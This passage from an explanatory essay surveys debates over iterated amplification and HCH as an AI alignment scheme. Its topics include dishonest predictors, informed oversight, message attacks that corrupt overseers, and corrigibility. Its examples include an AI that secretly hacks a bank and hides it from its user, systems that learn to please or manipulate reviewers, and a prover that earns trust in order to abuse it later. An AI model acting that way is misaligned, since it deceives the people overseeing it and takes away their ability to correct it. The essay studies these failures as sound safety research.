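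Christiano replied that he wasn't claiming that trustworthy parts always make a trustworthy whole. In his view, systems become dangerous because of specific optimization pressures, such as a search for whatever wins approval. He hoped to start with weak agents that contain no such pressures, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He agreed that trustworthy agents can still run a dangerous search together. He thought the disagreement over whether they could become highly capable without such a search was about how far thinking can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle it by experiment.

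The two also disagreed about where more thinking leads. Yudkowsky imagined a Go program that makes somewhat better moves when it runs longer. Repeatedly training a new program to predict the result of a longer run would help only up to the best play the original program could reach, however long it ran, because nothing outside the process measures who wins. Amplifying a person has the same limit. Christiano agreed that the method can't do better than letting the person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expects people to converge on good enough answers, even if each has only a short time. Yudkowsky was willing to trust a civilization of long-lived Christianos. He was much less hopeful about workers of below-average intelligence who last a day, and wasn't sure they would ever invent the wheel.

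### How exact the imitation has to be

Yudkowsky liked the approach for its idea of exact imitation. Suppose a developer trains a system to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether a program solves the cube, but much harder to test whether it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would avoid this problem, because its programs would have no hidden purposes that the programmer's own programs lacked.

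Yudkowsky argued that whether an inexact copy of a person is safe depends on how it differs from the original. If the only difference were that the copy is slightly less intelligent, the programs it writes would probably still be safe. If the copy is merely good enough that nobody can tell it from the person, it may have any flaw that people can't detect, including dangerous ones. Even a difference of a few characters between two texts can give them very different effects.

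Yudkowsky also thought that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a program that beats a historical Go master is easier than building one whose games a scholar can't tell from the master's. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, a system that could imitate a person in every respect would need all of that person's abilities and more. He concluded that developers would need a very powerful AI before they could begin, and that the method includes no way to make that AI safe.

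He recalled an earlier suggestion of Christiano's for getting honest imitations out of untrusted systems. Developers would train a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one is honest, ask a real person wherever the predictors disagree, and discard those that did badly. Yudkowsky estimated what this would cost. Suppose the tree exchanges 10¹⁵ messages, and a dishonest predictor needs to corrupt only 10⁹ of them. It can then tell the truth in all but one case in a million. To leave room for its false messages, it has to assign the true ones about 0.0001 per cent less probability than an honest predictor does. Each comparison with a real person therefore multiplies the odds in its favor by only 1 − 10⁻⁶. After a million comparisons they have fallen to

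(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

of what they were. Getting to odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes about seven million comparisons. Yudkowsky doubled this to allow for dishonest predictors that gamble and get lucky. Each comparison takes a person a day, so 14 million of them come to about 38,000 years of work, and he suspected that every dishonest predictor might need that many.

Christiano thought that a small, fixed number of comparisons per dishonest predictor would probably be enough under plausible assumptions. But he had also become pessimistic about the whole technique. He agreed that a system a million times slower than its competitors would be useless, and even a tenfold slowdown seemed almost hopeless to him.

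His main response was that he didn't expect exact imitation and wasn't relying on it. He hoped for two other safeguards. In the first, which he calls *informed oversight*, a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's thinking would notice when an action has a harmful purpose. The second is a set of techniques for finding situations where a model would behave badly, or for showing that there are none. Flawed copies would then make many mistakes and might not be very useful, but they wouldn't be dangerous. He said that if either safeguard proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed."

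Each round of amplification is supposed to supply the smarter overseer for the next, so that the gap between the best trustworthy system and the next one is always small. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the 2018 algorithm with Christiano, guessed that Yudkowsky would reply that a trustworthy system with an IQ of 199 would greatly help in building one with an IQ of 200, but that even a dim first trustworthy system would have to come from a learning process powerful enough to produce dangerous optimization of its own.

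The drawback of Christiano's answer is that it gives up the perfect imitation Hubinger's argument assumed, so most of the safety has to come from the oversight. The human at each node then serves more as a source of judgments for training than as a guarantee of safety. Christiano agreed with much of Yudkowsky's account of the difficulties, though he thought other approaches to alignment face them too. Yudkowsky didn't think the scheme worked but still recommended funding Christiano's research.

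### Whether more human reasoning is better reasoning

More fundamentally, Wei Dai doubts that human reasoning is reliable enough to be a good target for AI to approximate. He asked supporters how a future historian, having admitted that human reasoning is very unreliable, might finish the sentence "HCH was a good approximation target for AI because". As examples of unreliable reasoning, he mentioned people's overconfidence about morality and their responses to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you may take a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Most professional decision theorists apparently favor taking both boxes, which Wei Dai considers a mistake.

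Many of those theorists would say the mistake is his. Even if they are right, a sizable group of intelligent people has thought about a short, clearly stated problem for decades and still got it wrong. Questions about what people should value are less clearly stated, and no experiment settles them.

Copying a person doesn't average out such errors. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the 101 are copies who all find the same bad argument convincing, the majority is right no more often than one of them. Copies in a tree can also look for flaws and try different approaches, but they judge what they find with the same mind.

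Christiano's answer, as Wei Dai reported it in 2023, was that his case depends on the balance between attack and defense when teams of weaker agents oversee a stronger one, not on HCH being good. Jan Leike was then one of the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment project, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. He thought Christiano had in mind overseers who guide a system closely through every step of its work, which takes more human time but gives them more reason to trust the result. Leike was more interested in whether a smart system could get malicious code past a motivated human supervisor whose AI assistant is about as smart.

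In a December 2022 discussion, Christiano had described how this could work. A single network learns both to propose plans and to answer questions about them. People with AI help score the plans by their likely consequences and the answers by their accuracy. Both tasks use the same data and the same internal workings, so the supervising part can in principle use any information the planning part has. Christiano said his research focused on the cases where this fails because the planning part has information about a plan that the supervising part's answers leave out.

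This is a better argument than the claim that HCH gives wise answers, partly because people can test it. For example, a developer can hide a flaw in code and see whether the supervisors find it. But the argument claims much less. Christiano first offered HCH as a specification of a person's enlightened judgment, and a supervisor who can catch sabotage may still not know which of two moral theories is right. The reply therefore answers Wei Dai's objection only if people use such systems for work they can check and settle questions of value some other way.

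Wei Dai also said that, in practice, the burden of proof falls on skeptics, who have to produce convincing objections to stop an AI company's plan. He thought the companies should have much stronger theoretical foundations before they start, because if the plan fails, they will either have built an unaligned AI or be close to building one with no way to align it.

### What else a model of a person can do

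Imitating a person might be dangerous even if that person is reliable. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urge caution about any design that learns a model of people's preferences or thinking, and name iterated amplification as one with human modeling built into its basic setup.

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about checking the system's work. They also use the example of a mass transit system. Developers run an AI on invented data for a fictional city, and it produces a sensible-looking design with good supporting arguments. If the AI knows about transit but little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it has learned what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI has learned to please its reviewers. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high score is weaker evidence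 of what the student knows.

Even if the system has no human model, developers who keep rejecting bad designs and adjusting it will gradually favor versions whose faults they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker, because it acts between versions of the system rather than constantly during training.

This is a particular problem for HCH because X picks up H's biases, so H's approval of the finished X is poor evidence that X is right. If H overlooks the cost of buying land and X therefore leaves it out, H won't notice that it is missing. A useful check would have to come from something H's judgment didn't shape, such as the actual cost of past projects.

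A system with a good psychological model of people can also manipulate them more easily, because it can predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that developers may accidentally build something slightly different from what they intended, and that a system that models people well is close in design to one that manipulates them. They don't claim that an accurate imitation would manipulate anyone.

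They have two smaller concerns. The first is that a system trained to predict people, who pursue goals, may develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though they think human modeling adds only a little to this risk. The second is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *mind crime*, the mistreatment of simulated beings that can suffer. A detailed enough model of a person might have experiences, and a literal simulation of cousin_it's ten-level tree might create and end more than a billion lives, each one day long. Iterated amplification seems much less troubling here, because X learns to give the answers without running the tree, and predicting what someone would write may not require anything that feels.

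Kumar and Garrabrant say that their arguments aren't decisive. It is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want, and a transit system is for people anyway. They also note that some technical results from iterated amplification might carry over to a version in which an algorithm gives the feedback instead of a person.

In a conversation in 2021, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, told Garrabrant that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task. He said iterated amplification could produce a system that is excellent at physics but has learned little about people. Garrabrant replied that the overseers also judge *how* the system reaches its answers, and that those judgments carry a lot of information about people whatever the subject. Shah largely agreed, and guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system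 by ten but add only one per cent to a system for sales or marketing, which has to learn about people anyway.

Garrabrant's main concern had by then shifted to whether developers can see what a system is doing. He thought they might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but it seemed hopeless to him to tell whether a system was modeling people to help them or to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He also thought a physics-only system would be safer only up to a point, since a far more intelligent one might seek resources, quickly learn about people and act against them, and nobody would have trained it to help them.

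Garrabrant nevertheless considered iterated amplification one of the best plans available, because the system might work without containing much that is distinctively human. He imagined training people to follow a sufficiently reliable algorithm, so that the system would learn the algorithm and little about the people. A listener objected that the system would still pick up traces of the people. Garrabrant agreed that in theory it would, but thought developers might achieve something very useful before the traces began to matter.

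## The view that safety comes from written rules for splitting questions

Garrabrant's suggestion that people could learn to follow a reliable algorithm means trusting the algorithm instead of the people. William Saunders had already developed a version of this idea. Supporters of HCH often picture a sensible person at each node. Saunders thinks this picture leaves out the work of deciding beforehand how to split questions, which could keep the system safe as it grows.

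### Three readings of HCH

Saunders starts with Bob, a worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Bob gets a question in plain language, thinks about it briefly, asks other workers some subquestions and writes an answer. Someone who trusts this arrangement can point out that Bob means well and has ordinary human concepts, and that the workers write to each other in plain language, so anyone can check what they say. Their reasoning should therefore stay close to normal human reasoning and produce fewer strange misreadings of what people want.

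In Saunders's second reading, a safety team led by Alice lists 100 million questions that it claims capture all human reasoning. For each one, the team writes down which subquestions to ask and some simple code for combining the answers. Each "human" in HCH is then a lookup in this table. Since there is no Bob whose good character could justify trusting the system, trust has to come from the team's knowledge of AI safety, proofs about the system and tests of how it works in practice.

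If the table is too large to write out, Bob takes its place and works from a manual. Alice's team has worked out how to split questions safely and has run many experiments to learn how people like Bob behave after reading the instructions. Bob studies the manual and applies it while the team monitors his work. Saunders compares this to translation. Nobody could list the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any of them. Bob is in effect a compressed version of the table. The reasons for trusting the table also apply to him, and the team's knowledge of how he follows instructions is a further reason.

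Suppose the question is how much a city should discount future costs, as in the transit tree. Without guidance, Bob might answer "four per cent a year" because it sounds reasonable. An entry in Alice's table might instead call for asking what the residents have said and returning a range, with a note that the choice is theirs. With the manual, Bob could apply a general rule, such as never settling a question of value for the user, to a question whose wording the team had never seen.

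Saunders finds it hard to trust the unguided workers in a very large tree. They might hand control to an unsafe computation, deliberately or by accident, and good intentions aren't enough to help them recognize one. He leaves open how much safety design the system needs, but he thinks anyone judging whether HCH is safe should consider the table and the manual as well as the hired worker.

### Messages that could corrupt a person

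The case for written rules gets stronger if the person is only allowed to see very short messages. Christiano proposed such a limit in *Universality and security amplification* because some inputs might turn a well-meaning person against the system. He defines an *attack* as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating with the person they are talking to. An attack might be a clever argument for sabotage or a blackmail threat.

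More copies help against random lapses. If Christiano had an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed on one day in a million, a large group of his copies would hardly ever contain two who had it at once. But more copies don't help against an argument that every copy finds convincing, and any copy who reads it can pass it on. *Security amplification* is Christiano's term for the problem of combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

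His solution is to split every question until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. To make "simple" precise, he imagines picking questions at random by every strategy he might use that isn't actively evil. If µ(Q) is the probability of getting question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, using base-2 logarithms. The simplest attack on a person has complexity kᴬ. If the group can split every question into pieces less complex than kᴬ, any attack on the group has to be more complex than kᴬ. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

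This only works if subquestions are simpler than the questions they come from. Half the time, Christiano's random process picks a question and then one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. So if Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to subquestion Q′,

µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

For example, "when did [a] happen?" could come up when someone asks whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. With N = 16, the subquestion is simpler than its parents if at least 32 equally likely questions lead to it, so it has to drop roughly five bits of information about which question led to it. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition of complexity and expected that somebody could find a better one.

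Christiano then estimated how simple the pieces need to be. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He suspected that people looking for attacks on purpose would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by drawing questions at random, so ten people could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random questions in about a year. He would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful overseer who had been briefed on the dangers. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

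These are guesses about a search that he proposed but didn't report running. A random search can also miss rare questions. A question with a one in 10⁸ chance of coming up on each draw has about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 10⁸ draws.

### Replacing the person with a table

Limiting complexity also limits how many different questions the person can get. At most 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of at least one in 10⁸, because the probabilities can't add up to more than one. Saunders calls someone who works under such a limit a *low-bandwidth overseer*. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can read as much of the material as that time allows.

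Saunders worked out roughly how much a low-bandwidth overseer could see at once:

| Type of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |

The limit also applies to answers from other copies. A low-bandwidth overseer can pass longer material along but can't read it.

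If a low-bandwidth overseer can only ever receive 10⁸ different inputs, they could respond to each one in advance, and a table of those responses could then replace them. At 30 seconds per entry, this would take about 417 years of full-time work, which is within reach of a large organization. With 10³⁰ inputs it would be impossible. Saunders concludes that anyone who thinks a low-bandwidth overseer could do a task must also believe that a table could do it.

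The table still contains human judgment, since somebody has to fill it in. But people exercise that judgment beforehand, where a team can check and correct it, and once the table is finished, having a person at each node adds nothing. (The hand-written programs that played H in the 2018 toy experiments were a small-scale case of splitting questions without a person.)

Saunders noticed that people often mix the two kinds of overseer when they judge iterated amplification. They imagine a high-bandwidth overseer, which makes the method feel understandable and human. They also count Christiano's confidence in the method's favor, although he thought the version with a low-bandwidth overseer was most likely to work. Christiano thought that training the finished model against worst-case inputs might also secure the high-bandwidth version, even if its overseer remained open to attack. Hubinger, by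 contrast, thought the method generally needs a high-bandwidth overseer and doubted that a low-bandwidth one could do very much.

### Working on something nobody sees whole

Christiano's procedure for working within such limits is *meta-execution*, which builds on strong HCH. Pointers can refer to other messages as well as to other copies, so a copy can read one part of the material and pass on the rest unread.

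Suppose a copy receives "Which of [red] and [blue] costs more?", where each pointer leads to a budget of several hundred pages. Without opening either budget, the copy asks other copies for the two totals, gets back the pointers [green] and [purple], and asks another copy which total is larger. That copy can ask whether the two numbers have the same number of digits and, if so, compare them one digit at a time. The copies who add up a budget can keep splitting it in half until each copy handles only a digit or two.

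The system gives the first copy a budget of, for example, 10⁹ operations. Looking at something or sending a message uses one operation, and a copy who asks for help has to give the helper part of what is left. Anyone who runs out must reply immediately, even if only to explain that they need more. Messages and copies never change. Asking a copy something creates a new version who remembers the exchange and leaves the original as it was. Christiano chose this design so that each copy only has to know what reply would be helpful, without knowing how others are using a message.

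Adding up a budget is easy to split because arithmetic already consists of small explicit steps. Wei Dai asked about a harder task, finding the meaning of a twenty-word sentence beginning "Some of the undisciplined children in his class". Christiano proposed trying all 19 ways of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, the copy asks for the most plausible meanings of both parts, then asks how plausible each combination of meanings is. Other copies do the same with the parts, and some might search large databases to see how common a construction is.

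Wei Dai had chosen the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. It could be about some of the undisciplined children, or suggest that the undisciplined ones in general tended not to sit still. Christiano wasn't sure the method would find the second reading without a very large database search or a deliberate search for nearby meanings. He also hadn't worked through the whole tree, since it grows exponentially. A human reader might pick up both meanings without being able to say how.

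Christiano thought even a low-bandwidth overseer could recognize pictures. He based this on three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about an image that the judge can't see. One debater claims the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears. To defend this, that debater claims that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, then makes simpler claims about parts of those lines. If the debaters disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano found the honest debater could win quite easily, and he took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify the image by working upward from the pixels.

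The game is good evidence that "it's a cat" can depend on claims about pixels, but weaker evidence that copies could find those claims by themselves. The honest debater sees the whole picture and knows from the start that it's a cat, and the judge only has to follow the one line of argument the debaters disagree about. The tree, by contrast, has to work out what is in the picture from the pieces. Wei Dai added that the method needs people to know what distinguishes the categories. Most people can tell photographs of two similar-looking acquaintances apart but couldn't say which differences in the faces they rely on, so they couldn't write the subquestions.

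### A harmless-looking split

The best argument for written rules is a case where common sense fails. To answer "What does the user want me to do?", a sensible worker might ask what the user's values are, get a description V, and then ask which action is best according to V. Christiano argues in *Universality and security amplification* that these two subquestions together produce a system that isn't corrigible, even though each seems harmless.

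Suppose V counts the minutes that a transit plan saves commuters but leaves out noise. If the city consults residents, they will complain about the noise and the city will choose a plan that scores worse by V, so the best action according to V is to avoid consulting them. Nobody in the tree wanted to keep the residents from having a say. The copy who answered the second question received V as the standard, with no indication that it was somebody's estimate of what other people want.

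Christiano's alternative is to ask, "Given that my best guess about the user's values is V, what should I do?" The answer may be to find out more, because the guess could be wrong. Even if V includes some uncertainty, the copies also have to keep in mind that V is supposed to describe *the user's* values, and when they plan backward from a goal, they have to reject any step that would stop people from interfering. Saunders asked whether the original split would be acceptable with a better model of the user or a less aggressive search for the best action. Christiano replied that the split would never be robustly corrigible. He thought avoiding such questions throughout would probably require a larger tree.

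Christiano wrote in his post that dealing with this problem takes more than "being sensible" and that the person has to understand which kinds of optimization cause trouble. A sufficiently paranoid person might already manage, but Christiano expected success mainly because he expected researchers to make progress on the theory. That supports Saunders's view, since such knowledge belongs in a manual and there is little reason to expect a hired worker to have it.

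But someone has to write the rules, and this seems difficult. Wei Dai at first misunderstood the example because he assumed that V would include uncertainty, and he pointed out that Saunders had been confused by it too. Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. All three had thought hard about the method and still had this much trouble with one question, so a table of 100 million entries seems a long way off.

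### Foreseeing every mistake

Wei Dai objected that the table and the manual give up one of the main attractions of Christiano's approach. Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, had compared that approach with highly reliable agent design, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) program to work out the principles of sound reasoning mathematically. Dewey preferred Christiano's approach because a system that learns to reason in ways people endorse is more likely to cope with unanticipated problems. MIRI's approach depends on researchers finding and solving every critical problem before they build the system. Wei Dai asked whether Alice's team wouldn't be in the same position as MIRI's researchers if it had to write all the rules in advance.

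Saunders agreed that it is "to some extent". He thought the task might still be easier than MIRI's, because a table can be far larger than a mathematical theory and contain a lot of redundancy. For example, the team could automatically add misspelled versions of every question, or a thousand extra questions that check whether something has gone wrong. A worker with a manual can also notice a misspelling that the table doesn't cover, although a low-bandwidth overseer sees too little to notice much. Saunders accepted that the team would still need a way to correct every kind of faulty reasoning.

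Redundancy works well against mistakes people expect, such as misspellings, but less well against mistakes nobody has thought of, because a team that overlooked one in the main entries will probably overlook it in the thousand checks too. The checks help most when people with different assumptions write them.

The system might instead learn from its mistakes. In Saunders's example, an overseer looks in a database for information about a vase, finds nothing and breaks it. The system then records that vases are breakable, so the same lookup leads to more careful handling next time. Wei Dai thought most mistakes would be much harder to trace. If a translation is wrong because the system chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous sentence, the fault could lie anywhere in the huge subtrees used to weigh the two meanings. A programmer could check the intermediate results and find the first one that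 looks odd, but copies who see only fragments can't. Christiano expected to add the bad result to a record of past experience, rather than repair the tree this way, and to rely on the mechanism that makes decisions from that record. The designers would then have to get that mechanism right.

Rules that protect each copy may not protect the whole tree, either. One critic of meta-execution noted that the copies could still end up running a program that an attacker has hidden in the input. Christiano recognized the general problem. He worried about the harmless-looking split, and also that a large group might favor messages that are good at spreading, a concern that Wentworth also raises about persuasive arguments. Christiano hoped to handle this by applying the same protections to groups as to individuals, but he said he lacked the tools to analyze it.

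### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Splitting tasks into tiny pieces loses abilities that people have but can't explain. Wei Dai gave the example of someone who has learned French but may be able to translate a sentence only by reading it, without access to the knowledge that makes this possible. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposed to split such tasks anyway and accept the loss. After enough splitting, the system might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He called what remains an "impoverished overseer", who can respond to only the billion most common questions.

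This also affects Saunders's manual. He compared Bob to a translator, but translators are useful because they know things that aren't in any manual. Bob will translate badly if he only does what the manual says. But if he works the way translators do, his answers will depend partly on unwritten judgment that the team can't inspect.

Christiano thought the loss might be acceptable as long as the system learns to use outside help, such as human translators. Wei Dai replied that knowing how to be corrigible may be as hard to put into words as knowing French. To be helpful, people work out what someone means and needs, and weigh the request against that person's values and need to stay in control, but they can't explain most of how they do this. An overseer who has lost this knowledge would take ambiguous requests too literally without noticing the ambiguity. Learning it from outsiders brings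 back the original problem, since large questions expose the outsiders to attacks and small ones lose the same knowledge again. Wei Dai also wondered what the amplified system would then add over ordinary machine learning.

Christiano gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. He considered this a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the hack to keep the user from correcting it. He expected a capable system to avoid such mistakes, and thought it easier to reliably avoid undermining the user's control than to understand everything the user wants. Rules that aim only to preserve the user's control are easier to write, but the system still has to be competent enough to avoid serious harm, and that competence depends on the sort of knowledge that splitting questions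 removes.

A more formal decomposer is easier to inspect and contains less of the person's unstated judgment. Saunders thought that with a low-bandwidth overseer, people first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI then learns from that. Ozzie Gooen, another participant in the discussion, was less worried. He thought explicit reasoning is easier to predict than intuition and, with a very large budget, could outperform it on enough problems to be worthwhile. If it can't, he thought, the scheme has a serious problem, because even 15-minute tasks require a lot of explicit reasoning.

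### Who writes the table

Christiano hoped that the answers to a small set of simple questions could form a "core" for reasoning, from which a large enough tree could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behavior. The core would contain, for example, a method that people could use to find the correct theory of decision-making, rather than the theory itself. He thought that if MIRI's style of research proved useful, it would most likely be by finding such a core. Assuming that amplification works well, he gave about a 50 per cent chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand, and 50 per cent that it would use a messy one learned from people.

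Wei Dai suggested letting a tree of high-bandwidth overseers build the core, in case people can't do so without help. The tree would only need to stay safe for this one job, and people could check the result before using it. Another participant pointed out that if an attack had already corrupted the tree, the table it produced might contain the same attack and corrupt the people checking it. The suggestion may still work if the job is small enough. A tree with 10²⁰ nodes might be very likely to run into an attack, while one with 10¹⁵ might avoid it and still be large enough to write the table.

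## Whether people can split hard problems into small ones

A tree of copies can answer a hard question only if the person at each node, or the team that writes the manual, knows how to split it. Christiano thought much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky came down to how far people can do this. The optimistic view, called the *factored cognition hypothesis*, is that people can do hard thinking through many small, largely self-contained tasks.

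### What the hypothesis claims

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. You could look up facts or do a calculation in that time, but not learn a field of physics you have never heard of. Suppose you can also give tasks to 100 copies of yourself, who have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you get their answers at once. Together you can do about 25 hours of work. If each copy has 100 helpers too, the total rises to about 2,500 hours, and another level brings it to more than 250,000 hours, or 126 years of full-time work. The hypothesis is about how much of what one person could do in all that time can still be done when nobody gets more than 15 minutes.

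A task is *self-contained* if someone can do it without knowing what it is for. Colleagues on a project usually know what they are all working on, but a copy who receives an equation may not know that it comes from a physics problem. Each subtask also has to be easier than the task it came from and make sense to the person who gets it.

In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that HCH answers every question correctly. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts to make the hypothesis precise, pointed out that debate needs a weaker assumption. Debate still requires every correct answer to have a breakdown whose smallest parts the judge can verify, but a very capable debater searches for that breakdown, while in HCH people have to find it themselves.

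As an example of such a breakdown, Harth split a linear algebra proof into seven claims. One is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this without knowing what the theorem is about, but someone first had to realize that λ² + λ + 1 was the expression to examine.

### Any computation, one step at a time

One version of the hypothesis is certainly true, because strong HCH, in which copies can pass pointers, can carry out any computation. Ought's taxonomy of amplification methods suggests doing this by imitating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape according to fixed rules. Each copy performs one step by reading a single cell, applying the rule for the symbol there and handing over to the next copy. The tape can be as long as necessary, because each cell has pointers to its two neighbors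 and no copy has to look at the rest.

Suppose the tape reads 0111 and the first copy is given the rightmost cell. A copy whose cell contains a 1 changes it to 0 and gives the cell on its left to another copy. A copy whose cell contains a 0 changes it to 1 and stops. Three copies change a 1 to a 0, the fourth changes the 0 to a 1, and the tape now reads 1000. Together they have added one to seven in binary, and none of them needs to understand binary to do it.

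Ought (2018) tested this with software that records a person's actions and repeats them when the same situation comes up again. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. The software could then evaluate every other expression without him, including some whose evaluation never finishes. He had mostly passed pointers along without looking at what they pointed to, so the software could reuse his actions for other expressions.

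A tree can therefore run any program, but somebody has to find the program first. Researchers at Ought made the same point in 2018, saying that if such a system can't solve a problem, it is because people working on short tasks couldn't come up with the right program.

Universality doesn't help with safety either. After two examples, the software no longer needed input from Elkins, so his judgment couldn't affect anything it computed later. Yudkowsky worried in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that a whole tree of people could end up in this position. The alignment rationale requires the person at each node to understand the question well enough to notice a harmful step, and to choose each subquestion for reasons they would endorse. This is a much stronger version of the hypothesis, and no theorem about Turing machines supports it.

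Ought's taxonomy describes one way to give copies a wider view, in which a copy uses a command called "reflect" to turn the whole tree into data that other copies can examine for problems. Ought wrote that this would be difficult, probably for the same reasons any complex problem is hard to solve in small pieces. If the tree could reason well about something that large, it could use this ability to fix its other weaknesses, but it may need to fix those weaknesses before it can reason that well.

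### From calculus to general relativity

paulfchristiano guessed that cousin_it's ten-level tree was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity. With ten questions per person, the tree contains

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

people, who work for one day each. At 250 working days a year for 40 years, that equals about 111,000 careers, so a shortage of labor isn't the obvious problem.

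However, a billion of those days, or 90 per cent, belong to people on the lowest level, who have nobody to ask. The person at the top has one day for ten questions. If that is an eight-hour day, they have 48 minutes to think of each question, word it and absorb the answer. Any line from the top of the tree to the bottom passes through only ten people.

cousin_it doubted the guess because one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to describe what people at each level would typically do all day, but got no answer in that thread.

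Perhaps nobody in the tree has to be fluent. A copy can look up the rule for the slope of a product, apply it to one expression and return the result. This might be enough to solve textbook problems, but discovering general relativity seems harder. The theory explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. To ask a useful question about that, someone must first suspect that gravity and geometry are related, and it is hard to see how they could after a few hours with each subject.

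Researchers at Ought described a similar difficulty in May 2018. Someone who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved many easier ones and developed a feel for the concepts. People with 15 minutes each can't do that. They would need an explicit substitute, such as a translation of the book into a large network of propositions, so that they could ask which propositions imply which others. The researchers weren't sure how to do this, and they acknowledged that it resembles the symbolic AI of earlier decades, which tried to write knowledge as explicit rules and failed. They thought their main advantage was that a tree can use exponentially more work, because a trained model would learn to approximate the tree's answers and nobody would have to run the whole tree.

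### What Ramanujan saw

Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician famous for flashes of insight that he couldn't explain. In one story, someone gives him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to the right. If n is between 50 and 500, what are n and x?

The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2. A tree could solve the puzzle without any insight by asking one copy per street length to check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square. Of the 451 possible lengths, only n = 288 works, with x = 204.

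Ramanujan instead gave a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for streets of every length. One that does this is

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

Cutting the continued fraction off at successive points gives a sequence that begins 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408. In every other fraction, starting with 3/2, the top is 2n + 1 and the bottom is 2x, so 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204. When someone asked Ramanujan how he had solved the problem, he said that he had known at once the answer was a continued fraction, that he had asked himself which one, and that it had come to him.

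Alex Zhu used this story in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* to question Christiano's hope that HCH would *epistemically dominate* the AI systems it supervises, which means roughly that it would know anything relevant that they know. Zhu asked whether HCH could do this with an AI that proves theorems the way Ramanujan did. He thought explicit, step-by-step reasoning was good enough to check Ramanujan's work, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of his roughly 3,900 results. But he saw no reason to expect such reasoning to reproduce the intuitions that led to those results. As far as he knew, no mathematician since had reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

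The street puzzle is an easy case because a tree can try every possible answer. That search would give the answer for one range of street lengths but show nothing about the pattern, and most interesting theorems can't be found by checking a list of 451 candidates.

A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought Zhu made Ramanujan sound too exotic. The commenter argued that Ramanujan probably didn't think in a wholly different way from other brilliant mathematicians, so anything that can imitate today's Fields medalists should be able to imitate him. That seems reasonable, but cousin_it's objection applies to Fields medalists too.

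According to another reply, HCH may rely on an intuition because it works. If people have checked hundreds of the system's claims against proofs and found them all true, they have ordinary evidence that the next one is true. This reasoning fails if the system makes true claims only to earn trust that it intends to abuse later. A record of correct answers can't rule that out, so HCH would need information about what is going on inside the system.

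Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the theorem prover, working out how and why it succeeds and then reasoning in the same way. He found this plausible but thought it might take a great deal of computation. Christiano had assumed that if HCH could simulate a computation in N steps, it could do at least as well as that computation in kN steps, for some modest k. With k = 10 and N = 1,000,000, that is ten million steps. If the number of steps needed to understand a computation grows with the square of its size instead, HCH would need a trillion. Wei Dai thought people might first need a good theory of *logical uncertainty*, meaning how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Another commenter suggested that HCH could treat any computation it can't understand within its step limit as suspect. That would be safer, but people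 couldn't use the prover's best ideas.

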